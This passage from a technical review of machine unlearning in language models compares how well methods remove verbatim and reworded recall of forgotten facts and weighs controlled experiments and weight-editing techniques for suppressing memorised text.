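| Before unlearning | 63.8 | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained reference | 35.5 | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 22.5 | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient difference | 26.3 | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent, KL retain term | 27.1 | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| NPO | 40.5 | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 29.9 | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 |
| NPO, KL retain term | 29.7 | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
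| RMU | 44.5 | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Task vector | 33.3 | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |
| TAU | 12.5 | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

Seven of the nine methods bring verbatim overlap below the reference level, but the models from all nine still score five to eleven times the reference on the unique facts. For example, the task-vector model's verbatim overlap is within about two points of the reference, but it scores 35.3 on the unique facts, compared with 5.2 for the reference. Jeung and colleagues conclude that most methods remove the surface text but do not erase the deeper knowledge.

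In percentage terms, however, the score on the unique facts fell more than verbatim overlap for seven of the nine methods. The task-vector model, for example, lost 58% of its score on the facts and 48% of its verbatim overlap. Percentages give a different result from the comparison with the reference because the two scores have different floors. A model that has never seen the forget document can continue its biographies fairly well, but can hardly ever guess an invented professor's hobby or office number. The reference accounts for both floors, so it is the better measure, and by that measure the models lost factual knowledge more slowly than verbatim text.

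Some of the low verbatim overlap may come from the loss of facts that the unlearned models should have kept, rather than from forgetting the wording. Half of the biographies in the forget document are about shared professors, and a model needs to know their details to continue those texts well. The unlearned models lost many of these details. The task-vector model's score on shared facts fell from 98.6 to 62.4, while the reference stayed at 98.3. Scoring the verbatim test only on the 12 unique professors would separate the two causes.

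Across the nine methods, the verbatim score and the score on the unique facts correlate at 0.79, or at about 0.59 after controlling for the score on retained facts. Methods that remove more verbatim recall therefore tend to remove more factual recall too, and general damage to the model explains only part of this. However, the two versions of gradient ascent with a retain term have almost the same verbatim overlap, 26.3 and 27.1, but score 38.2 and 24.9 on the unique facts. TAU, which targets memorised passages, has by far the lowest verbatim overlap but scores higher on the unique facts than plain gradient ascent.

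The stopping rule also affects these comparisons. Jeung and colleagues ended each run after the first epoch in which the score on retained facts fell below 70. Since they checked only once per epoch, some methods stopped just under 70 (NPO at 69.6) and others near 50 (NPO with training on the retain set at 51.1). Part of the difference in how much these two methods forgot therefore comes from when they stopped.

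### What could explain the disagreement

The comparisons differ in several ways at once.

| Comparison | Change of prompt | How hard the methods ran | Retrained reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 on TOFU | Paraphrased question | Hard: exact ROUGE falls to about 0.4 | No | Both end in a similar range at every size |
| MUSE Books | From continuing text to answering questions | Hard: verbatim score near zero for most | Yes | Both at or below the reference, or close to it |
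| UGBench, TOFU | Paraphrased question | Gently: exact probability stays at 79–98% | Yes | Both stay far above the reference |
| UGBench, Harry Potter | Paraphrased question | Moderately: exact probability falls to 65–82% | Yes | Both fall by about the same percentage |
| ORT pilot | From questions or running text to other formats | Moderately: the probability falls by up to 58% | No | Smaller falls in less familiar formats |
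| DUSK | From continuing text to answering questions | Until retained facts suffer | Yes | Text below the reference for most, facts above it |

Much of the difference between results comes from how strongly the researchers applied each method. Gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-2-7B left the training answer with a probability of 83% in UGBench, but only 17% in Di Gennaro and colleagues' main experiment. The stronger run also reduced utility far more, from 0.63 to 0.46. The two tests differ slightly, because the first run removed 5% of the authors in the dataset and the second removed 10%. The strength can vary even within one paper. SimNPO left an exact ROUGE score of 0.65 on Llama-2 and about 0.38 on Qwen2.5. A weak run leaves recall largely intact on both exact and reworded prompts, so anyone who looks only at the reworded score will conclude that forgetting did not generalise.

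How much the two prompts differ also explains part of the variation in results. When the test paraphrases a question but keeps the same name and answer, exact and reworded recall fall together in every one of these experiments in which exact recall falls substantially. The evidence that one can fall without the other comes mainly from tests that change more than the wording, such as tests that use multiple choice, require an extra step of reasoning, or ask for facts instead of recitation. The clearest example is refusal training, where refusals carried over to paraphrased questions in UGBench but hardly at all to multiple-choice questions in Ye and colleagues' pilot, though the models and facts were different.

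Neither explanation covers the two halves of MUSE. In the same paper, NPO+KLR, SimNPO and RMU lowered factual knowledge to the reference level or below on Books, but left it well above that level on News. The change of prompt was the same on both halves, and NPO+KLR and SimNPO pushed verbatim recall below the reference on both. The results may differ because the two halves started from different base models and different amounts of knowledge. Novels about one set of characters may also be easier to forget as a whole than hundreds of unrelated news articles. But if so, unlearning the novels should seriously damage performance on the retained wiki articles, which are about the same characters, and NPO+KLR left the score on those almost unchanged.

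UGBench reports a similarly puzzling result. After gradient ascent on Llama-2, the probability of the answer to a reworded TOFU question was 29% when the forget set had 40 questions and about 60% when it had 200 or 400, although the utility scores were almost the same. Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each method, which may explain the difference, but the size of the forget set might also have its own effect.

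The starting gap between wordings is also unexplained. Rewording a question lowered the nearly untouched models' probabilities by about 30 points on TOFU and only 5 on Harry Potter. The TOFU facts were new to the model and came from a single set of fine-tuning questions, whereas the Harry Potter facts had probably appeared many times in pretraining, in many wordings. The GPT-4 paraphrases may also have been closer to the originals. None of these comparisons varied the number of wordings in which a model had learned a fact while keeping the fact and the test questions the same.

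## Controlled experiments on how the facts were learned

The benchmark results can't show why rewording affects recall of TOFU facts so much more than recall of Harry Potter facts, because the two sets differ in too many ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts and controlling how the model learns them. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the same facts in one wording, in three wordings, or mixed together in paragraphs, and then applied the same unlearning methods to each model.

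### One wording or several

The first dataset, Eval-DU+, contains 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 invented people. A typical fact is "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", which GPT-4o reworded as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". The second dataset, TOFU+, adds rewordings of TOFU's questions and answers. On Eval-DU+, a model's score is the probability of the key word ("father" in the first sentence) given the words before it. On TOFU+, it is the probability of the whole answer.

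The table shows these scores before unlearning, for the sentences used in training and for wordings the model had never seen.

| Model and dataset | Learned in one wording: training text / new wording | Learned in three wordings: training text / new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Eval-DU+ | 0.95 / 0.47 | 0.92 / 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Eval-DU+ | 0.97 / 0.39 | 0.95 / 0.61 |
| Llama-2-7B, TOFU+ | 0.99 / 0.12 | 0.99 / 0.16 |

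Training Llama-2 on three wordings of a fact roughly halves the gap between exact and reworded recall on Eval-DU+. This supports the idea that recall of Harry Potter facts is more robust to rewording because the training data stated them in many ways. The gap on TOFU+ hardly changes, probably because the new wording also rewords the answer, and learning a fact doesn't make that particular sentence more likely than other ways of stating it.

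Wu and colleagues then randomly selected 100 of the Eval-DU+ facts as the forget set and applied gradient ascent or the task-vector method to try to unlearn them. The unlearning texts were also new wordings, either one or three per fact.

To compare models that start with different amounts of knowledge, they increased the strength of unlearning in steps and recorded the average score on the forget facts, $u$, and on the retained facts, $r$. With $u_0$ and $r_0$ for the scores before unlearning, their measure is the area under the resulting curve:

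$$\text{Norm-AUC} = \int_0^1 \frac{r}{r_0}\; d\!\left(\frac{u}{u_0}\right).$$

If both scores fall at the same rate, the area is 0.5, and unlearning is not selective. If the model loses every forget fact before any retained one, the area is 1. If the curve consists of two straight lines that meet where 50% of the forget score and 80% of the retained score remain, the area is 0.65.

The next table gives this area for new wordings, averaged over the two methods and the two kinds of unlearning text.

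| How the model learned the facts | Llama-2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Gemma-2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Llama-2-7B, TOFU+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording for every fact | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Three wordings for forget facts only | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Three wordings for retained facts only | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Three wordings for every fact | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Training on extra wordings of a fact makes it harder to remove and easier to keep. When every fact has extra wordings, the net effect is a small improvement of 0.01 to 0.05. Wu and colleagues report the same pattern for a third model, Qwen3-4B, and for the gradient difference method. They suggest that paraphrases lead a model to store knowledge in a more structured way, which unlearning can target more precisely.

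A simpler explanation is that the model gives some facts a higher probability than others before unlearning. Suppose that facts learned in one wording start with a probability of 0.47 and those learned in three start with 0.68, as for Llama-2 on Eval-DU+. Suppose also that each unlearning step lowers the log-odds of a forget fact twice as much as those of a retained fact, regardless of how many wordings each was learned in. The area is then 0.69 when all facts are learned in one wording, 0.63 when only the forget facts have extra wordings, 0.77 when only the retained facts do, and 0.71 when all do. Gemma's results follow the same order, with differences of similar size. Gradient alignment is the same in all four cases, so the results don't require any change in how the model organises its knowledge.

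The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of varied wording from the effect of repetition. Models trained for the same number of epochs in both conditions, so a fact with three wordings appeared in three times as many training examples. A control that repeated one sentence three times would show how much the varied wording contributes.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, is more useful for comparing exact and reworded recall because it scored both after unlearning. Learning the facts in three wordings matched or beat learning them in one in 39 of 48 comparisons on the training text and 44 of 48 on new wordings. The 48 comparisons come from 24 settings, each scored with two versions of the area. Across these settings, the gains on the two kinds of text correlate at about 0.5, so where extra wordings made unlearning more selective on the training text,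 they tended to do so on new wordings too.

Exact and reworded recall differed most when the model had learned TOFU+ in one wording and gradient ascent used that same wording. The area was 0.90 on the training text and 0.65 on new wordings. With three wordings in training, the figures were 0.78 and 0.62. Unlearning the exact training text therefore affects that text most selectively when the model has learned no other wording. Some of the difference comes from the measure, though. The score of 0.12 on reworded answers probably reflects general familiarity with TOFU-style sentences as much as knowledge of an author. Unlearning would reduce that familiarity equally for forgotten and retained authors, moving the area towards 0.5.

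### Facts that share a paragraph

Most text states several facts at once, and someone may want only one of them removed. To study this, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write three versions of a paragraph combining all the facts about each person, then fine-tuned models on the paragraphs. The 100 facts to forget stayed the same, so each paragraph contained on average one of them and seven or eight facts to keep.

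| What the model learned from, and what it had to forget | Llama-2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Gemma-2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Llama-2-7B, TOFU+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate texts in three wordings, scattered facts | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Paragraphs, scattered facts | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Paragraphs, every fact about certain people | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Paragraphs with one sentence per fact, scattered facts | 0.64 | 0.59 | Not tested |

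Unlearning scattered facts from these paragraphs was hardly selective, and Gemma lost the facts it was meant to keep slightly faster than those it was meant to forget. Unlearning all the facts about particular people worked somewhat better. Keeping the paragraphs but giving each fact its own sentence recovered most or all of the loss on Eval-DU+.

Gradient alignment explains this result better than how firmly the model held the facts. In the 2025 version, Llama-2 gave new wordings an average probability of 0.46 after learning from paragraphs and 0.47 after learning from single sentences, yet the area was about 0.1 lower for paragraphs. If the model learned Richard Perry's job, wife and birthplace from one intertwined sentence, the gradients for the three facts may point in similar directions, so a step that lowers the probability of one also lowers the others. The unlearning texts stated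 each fact separately, so any overlap must come from how the model had stored the facts. However, Wu and colleagues did not measure gradients and leave the mechanism for later work.

The TOFU+ column needs some caution. The 2025 version describes a forget set of all the questions about two authors, and the 2026 version describes one of 40 questions spread over many authors, but both versions report the same scores for models trained on separate texts. One of the descriptions is probably wrong for those scores. The Eval-DU+ results don't have this problem.

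These experiments show that alignment between wordings of the same fact makes forgetting generalise, but alignment between different facts makes selective unlearning harder. Paragraphs that mention several facts in varied ways may increase both kinds of alignment. If so, a model trained on natural text could forget a fact in every wording but also lose neighbouring facts.

### The sentence template and the key word

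Two prompts can also have similar gradients because they share a sentence pattern. Yoon, Hong and colleagues studied this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) while investigating why fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back forgotten content. They made a Llama-2-7B chat model unlearn ten TOFU authors and focused on questions that ask for an author's full name, given a birthplace and date of birth. The answers mostly follow the template "The full name of the author born in … is …", in which only the name has to be forgotten.

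They compared each of these questions with other questions about the same author and with questions asking for a different author's name. In the unlearned models, the target questions' gradients were much more similar to those of the questions about different authors than to those of the other questions about the same author. Sharing a template therefore mattered more for gradient alignment than sharing a subject. A paraphrase usually keeps the subject but changes the template, so its gradient may differ from the original's more than its meaning suggests.

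To see what unlearning had suppressed, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into template tokens and key-word tokens, and computed

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}},$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in that group. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means that the template became improbable faster than the name. This fits the gradient account. Ten answers with the same template produce ten similar gradients for its words, which add up, while ten different names produce gradients that have less in common.

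They then tested whether the model failed to give the name because it had lost the template. They asked the unlearned model the original question and supplied the answer's opening words, up to the name. The model gave the correct name about 90% of the time, even at stages of unlearning where it hardly ever did so unaided. With only ten authors, one name changes this rate by about ten points, but the difference is too large to depend on one or two names. The model could still give most of the names when it didn't have to produce the words leading up to them.

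Metrics that score whole answers can therefore fall sharply while the model can still supply the fact. Even a test that looks only for "Valparaíso" in a free reply can miss the fact, because a model asked about Maren Oskeli may begin with an unfamiliar sentence and never get to the city. Supplying the correct opening and scoring only the key word avoids both problems.

Paraphrasing only the question doesn't help, because the answer still follows the same template. Some of the close agreement between exact and reworded scores in UGBench may therefore reflect lost templates and be weak evidence about the facts. This is less of a problem for Wu and colleagues' Eval-DU+ results, which are scored only on the key word, than for their TOFU+ results.

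Yoon and colleagues propose varying the questions in the forget set before unlearning. They had GPT-4o rewrite each name question in a different form and kept the answers the same. With these questions, the loss ratio approached 1, so the name became improbable along with the template. When they supplied the opening of the answer, the model gave the name 30% of the time after 25 unlearning steps and never in the later tests.

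General damage alone can't explain the improvement, because the model unlearned with the varied questions forgot the names more completely and was also less damaged. Both models had lost most of their knowledge of the retained authors, but the word-overlap score on those authors was 0.41 with the varied questions and 0.10 with the original forget set. The probability of the correct answer was 0.06 and 0.004, respectively. It is less clear why varying only the questions protects against a problem in the answers. Yoon and colleagues argue that similar questions and similar answers reinforce each other, and that varying either one is enough to break the pattern.

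Wu and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect. For models that had learned Eval-DU+ in one wording, using three unlearning texts instead of one raised the area by 0.07 with the task-vector method and by 0.01 to 0.04 with gradient ascent. The extra texts made no difference on TOFU+. Varied texts seem to help most when they are in the forget set, because adding them to the original training makes a fact harder to remove.

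### Links between facts

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether a fact's links to other facts predict how well it survives unlearning. They used text from the Harry Potter novels and from Wikipedia articles about United States senators who served between 2000 and 2010, rather than invented facts. For each source, they built a network linking names that occur together in the text, with each link weighted by how often they do.

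Their main entanglement score for a prompt $x$ adds up the names it mentions:

$$M_9(x) = \sum_{n \in N_x} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n,\,R)}.$$

Here $N_x$ is the set of names in the prompt, $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often name $n$ appears in it, and $\text{hops}(n, R)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest of a few central names, $R$. A prompt that mentions Harry Potter once and a minor character two links away scores $1 + 0.85^2 \approx 1.72$. If it also mentions Ron and Hermione, two other central characters, it scores about 3.72. The score depends mostly on how many names the prompt contains, so it reflects the wording at least as much as the fact.

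Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, using 1,200 prompts per subject. They compared two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the 2023 paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, retrains the model to continue the forget text in generic ways. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retained text. The table gives the correlation between entanglement and the proportion of factual content in the model's replies.

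| Stage | Pearson correlation | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 | 15–26% |
| After WHP | 0.16 to 0.33 | 3–11% |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 | 2–6% |

After GA+KL, the correlation was negative for both subjects and all four models. Uniform suppression would weaken a positive correlation without reversing it. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent disturbs those weights again and again. The first-order calculation gives the same prediction. If the forget set contains facts $j = 1, \dots, n$ with gradients $g_j$, a step on all of them changes fact $i$ by about

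$$\Delta \log \pi_i \approx -\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_i \cdot g_j,$$

so a fact whose gradient aligns with many others falls faster than an isolated one. WHP replaces the continuations without pushing down the original ones directly, which may leave more of the links intact.

To test whether entanglement causes the difference, the researchers rewrote 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts per subject. They added names to the low-scoring prompts and removed them from the high-scoring ones, then used a measure of text similarity to check that the meaning had stayed the same. The table shows the average factual content before and after rewriting.

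| Change to the prompt | WHP model | GA+KL model |
|---|---|---|
| Names added | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Names removed | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

All four changes are in the direction the correlations predict, and they are strikingly large given how little variance the correlations explain. But the rewriting changed more than entanglement. In one example, a prompt about Ted Kennedy voting against "the bill" became one about the 2003 Medicare act, with three other senators who supposedly joined him. One of them, Paul Wellstone, had died the year before. The new prompt contains different claims, so it isn't a paraphrase in the sense used for exact and reworded recall. A prompt with more facts also gives the model more true material to repeat, and under the published instructions the automated judges rate only how much of the reply is factual, without reference to any particular fact.

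The GA+KL results also conflict with one another. Before any rewriting, the high-scoring prompts produced more factual content than the low-scoring ones (0.37 against 0.13), even though the overall correlation was negative. Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average entanglement, yet they raised factual content in all eight GA+KL models. For Harry Potter, the average rose from about 11% with the original prompts to 28%. The negative correlation holds among prompts of the same style, so it is compatible with this difference between styles, but it isn't a general rule that more entangled prompts produce less factual content after GA+KL.

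The program Shah and colleagues used to compute the score also probably differs from their published formula. They give an example of a prompt whose score rose from 1.37 to 71.2 through reframing. Under the formula, each mention of a name adds at most 1, so a score of 71.2 would require at least 72 mentions in one prompt. The study is good evidence that names in a prompt affect what an unlearned model reveals and that this effect depends on the method, but it is much weaker evidence that the method disrupted the links between facts.

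### Unlearning tasks, and the stage of training

An earlier study, *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024), tried to make models forget whole tasks by fine-tuning them on examples with random labels until they answered those examples at random. For some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the forgetting carried over to new examples. For others, including science questions and physical common sense, models still answered new examples correctly, even ones very similar to those they had forgotten.

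Task difficulty did not predict how far forgetting generalised. Forgetting tended to generalise further when the model was initially less confident and when its internal representations of the training examples varied less, although both relationships were weak. The gradient account would predict both, because similar representations produce more closely aligned gradients in the last layer and a less confident answer is easier to overturn. Still, a new science question usually requires a different fact, so failing to forget it isn't the same as failing to forget a paraphrase.

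The stage of training may matter too. In some settings, a model first memorises its training data and only much later starts to do well on new data, which is called grokking. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) applied the same unlearning methods before and after grokking, and found that models unlearned faster and with less damage afterwards. The gradients of forget and retain examples were also less aligned in the grokked models. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, with one smaller experiment on a language model trained on TOFU-like data.

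This seems to contradict Chang and Khanna's conclusion that memorisation makes unlearning easier. However, the grokking study compared two stages of the same training run, while Chang and Khanna compared networks trained on data with different amounts of noise. A model can also separate training examples from each other by memorising the noise in each one or by learning features that distinguish them. Neither result shows whether a language model that has learned a fact more generally will lose exact and reworded recall together.

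### What fine-tuned facts can show about pretraining

Invented facts give researchers control over the experiment, but the model learns them late, in a few passes over one to three similar texts, while a well-known real fact may appear thousands of times in different contexts throughout pretraining.

Some of the results probably carry over to pretrained models. Training on Eval-DU+ used the same next-token objective as pretraining, and the smaller gap between wordings after varied training fits the small gap for Harry Potter. Extra texts made a fact harder to remove, and *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) similarly found that knowledge that appears more often in pretraining data is harder to unlearn. But in that data, as in the fine-tuning experiments, it is difficult to separate frequency from variety of wording.

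The effect of entangled paragraphs is harder to predict at that scale. Pretraining text mixes facts as the Eval-DU+ paragraphs do, which should make selective unlearning difficult. But the same fact also appears alongside different facts in different documents, so the model might learn to treat it separately. The three paragraphs about each invented person all contain the same facts, so they can't test this. The Harry Potter and senator experiments don't settle it either, because Shah and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the whole subject before unlearning part of it.

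Suppressed templates may be less of a problem for facts that a model has learned in many sentence forms. But this depends heavily on the forget set, because a developer who writes hundreds of questions and answers in the same form could introduce a shared template that was not in the pretraining data.

Wu and colleagues didn't test pretraining because most public models' training data is unavailable and pretraining a model on a large controlled corpus was too expensive. Researchers could run a smaller version of that experiment by planting invented facts in a pretraining corpus and independently varying the number of repetitions, wordings and neighbouring facts. Unlearning the invented facts would show which of the three determines whether exact and reworded recall fall together.

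## Attempts to remove verbatim recall alone

If a model used some of its weights only for reciting text, a developer could switch those weights off. The model would lose exact recall but still answer reworded questions about the same text. Since 2024, several groups have searched trained models for such weights or changed the training to create them.

### Planting passages in Pythia

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, concluded that no weights are dedicated to recitation. They took checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, and continued training two copies of each on the same data, but inserted extra passages into one copy's data at regular intervals. The passages came from a pool of 100, each 256 tokens long and newer than Pythia's training data. A second pool contained the same passages with their tokens shuffled.

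The 6.9-billion-parameter model did not memorise an ordinary passage after seeing it once in a batch of 128. It could recite about 12 tokens of the passage, compared with about 5 for a shuffled one. With repeated exposure, later checkpoints memorised longer stretches than earlier ones, and ordinary passages were usually easier to memorise than shuffled ones. Recitation therefore seems to draw on general knowledge of how text continues. If the model instead stored each passage under a distinctive label, shuffled text should have been at least as easy to memorise, because its token combinations are more unusual.

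To find what triggers recitation, Huang and colleagues replaced the activations for one token of a passage's opening with activations from unrelated text, one layer at a time, and checked whether the next token changed. Tokens later in the passage depended on the opening less often. Many depended instead on nearby words, as a closing bracket depends on the bracket it closes, and no single activation encoded the whole passage.

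They also copied activations from the model that had memorised the passages into the one that had never seen them. The second model already predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens without help. For the rest, copying from a single layer could produce the next token or two, but almost never four. To find out whether a component's weights held the memory, they compared copying its input with copying its output. If $p_{\text{none}}$, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the success rates when they copied neither, the input, and the output,

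$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}.$$

With success rates of 10%, 34% and 50%, $R$ would be 0.6, meaning that weights not trained on the passage can reproduce 60% of the component's effect. $R$ was above 0.5 for most components and about 0.3 for a few in the early layers, which probably hold some passage-specific information. However, the copied input already contains whatever earlier layers retrieved, so a high $R$ in a later layer does not rule out a separate memory in an earlier one.

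Huang and colleagues then tested unlearning on GPT-Neo, a 125-million-parameter model that could continue certain 50-token prompts with the next 50 tokens of the training text. They made the model unlearn these continuations and tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt. Some variants moved the start or end of the prompt, and others replaced one word with a similar one. The table gives the average number of tokens that the unlearned models still reproduced, counting only the variant that recovered the most tokens for each passage.

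| Method | Original prompt | Best prompt with moved boundaries | Best prompt with one word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the models could recite 22% of passages in full with the original prompt and 56% with the variants.

The best of 1,000 attempts will nearly always beat a single attempt, so these numbers don't show how a typical variant performed. Some of the moved prompts also included up to 20 tokens of the continuation. But a model with no memory of a passage would hardly ever reproduce 50 tokens of it, whatever the prompt. For at least a third of the passages, unlearning had blocked recall from the original prompt but left the text recoverable from a close variant.

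### Ranking weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found more separation than Huang and colleagues had. They looked for directions in the weights that recitation in general uses more than other tasks do, and did not try to locate individual passages.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Moving them in a direction that holds one memorised passage greatly raises the loss on that passage but hardly changes it on other text. Averaged over a large sample, curvature is therefore low for such a direction and high for one that many texts use. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should affect recitation most.

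Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature with an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix $W$, let $a$ be the activations entering it and $g$ the gradient of the loss at its output. K-FAC uses the two averages

$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top].$$

If $G$ has eigenvectors $u_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and $A$ has eigenvectors $v_j$ with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, then

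$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j,$$

and the component $u_i v_j^\top$ has curvature $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the others to zero. With $\lambda = (9, 1)$ and $\mu = (8, 2)$, the four curvatures are 72, 18, 8 and 2, so a threshold of 60% keeps only the first component.

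They applied this threshold to two matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, and estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. The calculation needs no forget set, although they used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

For comparison they used BalancedSubnet, a method that Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*. It trains a mask that switches off individual weights to raise the loss on memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. On the paper's largest Pythia model, BalancedSubnet cut the share of memorised passages from 89% to 7%, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose from 19.5 to 22.7. A version that wasn't trained to keep the loss low on other text cut the share to 3% but raised perplexity to 29.4.

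The next table gives the results for OLMo-2. The model must continue corpus passages for 48 tokens and historical quotations for 8. Near-exact recall means that at least 75% of the continuation matches, measured by edit distance.

| Model | Corpus passages, exact / near-exact | Quotations, exact / near-exact | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, before editing | 99.9% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% | 19.0 |
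| 7 billion, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% / 11.0% | 60.0% / 79.0% | 23.6 |
| 7 billion, curvature edit | 3.4% / 8.8% | 16.1% / 23.8% | 22.8 |
| 1 billion, before editing | 98.5% / 99.4% | 98.5% / 99.0% | 23.2 |
| 1 billion, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% / 5.0% | 57.0% / 66.0% | 25.4 |
| 1 billion, curvature edit | 2.8% / 7.2% | 27.7% / 39.9% | 26.5 |

The corpus passages in this table come from a part of the collection that Merullo and colleagues did not use to fit BalancedSubnet's mask. Switching off weights to stop the model reciting passages from another part also stopped it reciting most of these. This suggests that the model relies partly on the same weights to recite different passages, though apparently less so for quotations, most of which it could still recite.

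Merullo and colleagues count the curvature edit's effect on quotations as a strength, which it is for a developer who wants to stop recitation of any kind, but it would be an unwanted side effect for one who has to remove certain passages and keep everything else. Both methods also made ordinary prediction worse, and in the smaller model the curvature edit worsened it more than BalancedSubnet did. A simpler edit, which drops the smallest singular values of a few weight matrices and needs no data, did about as well as the curvature edit on the larger model, with 17.5% of quotations left and a perplexity of 22.5. Ranking directions by curvature may therefore matter less than removing rarely used ones.

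### What the curvature edit left intact

The edit affected other abilities very unevenly.

| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

The model could still answer factual questions when the prompt supplied the text, so it had lost stored facts but kept most of its ability to understand questions. Perplexity alone would not distinguish a loss of facts from a loss of understanding. The edited model worked through one arithmetic word problem with the same steps as the original, but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorised such sums or calculates them with narrowly used directions.

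The effect also depended on how common the type of fact was. Performance on the rarest relations, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78%, while performance on common ones, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. This fits the theory, because a common fact comes up in many texts, so the directions that support it have higher average curvature.

Some of the gap between recitation and factual recall comes from the length of the outputs. If the edit gave every token an independent 7% chance of being wrong, the model would recite a 48-token continuation correctly only 3% of the time but get a three-token answer right 80% of the time. Those numbers are close to the observed ones for corpus passages and factual questions. The quotations are better evidence that the edit was selective, because the model got only 16% of the eight-token continuations right, compared with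 the 56% expected from the same 7% chance. The factual questions were unrelated to the memorised passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model kept the facts in those passages.

Merullo and colleagues also tested prompts with moved boundaries, which raised the average match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet. They describe both methods as more robust than gradient ascent in the tests by Huang and colleagues, where the match rose by 16 tokens. Proportionally, however, the match roughly doubled with both methods and rose by 84% with gradient ascent. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed the text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

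### Correcting only some tokens

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, looked for recitation in particular tokens instead of particular weights. At each position they compared the model with a reference model that had seen less of the text:

$$\omega_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top 10% of positions accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive difference. This is consistent with the finding that a model fills in much of a memorised passage by ordinary prediction.

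Their method leaves the weights alone and changes an activation $h$ only when its response to a probe direction $u$ passes a threshold. In the simplest case,

$$h' = h - \beta\,(u^\top h)\,v \quad \text{if } |u^\top h| > \epsilon,$$

where $v$ is the direction of the correction and $\beta$ its strength. Zhang and colleagues report about as much suppression as strong baselines achieve, at a tenth to a hundredth of the computing cost of methods that rely on optimisation. Because the weights don't change, this is suppression by design.

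The tokens with the largest differences between the two models often carry facts. After "Maren Oskeli was born in", both models would predict a place, but only the one trained on her biography would predict "Valparaíso". A correction at that token could therefore remove the fact along with the passage, unless the model's activations differ between reciting the biography and answering a question about it. Zhang and colleagues offer a variant that acts only after two high responses in a row, because a single one may reflect something the model has legitimately learned.

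### Making memory separable during training

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, argue that ordinary training mixes memorised text with general ability, and that the training itself has to change. They trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 short children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second dataset, the repeated items ended in random tokens. They used two existing methods to find and remove the neurons responsible for the repeated text. Removing ordinary stories damaged the model more than removing random strings. One method removed the random strings very effectively but had trouble with the stories. Baluta and colleagues' translation model also lost less general ability when it unlearned random strings.

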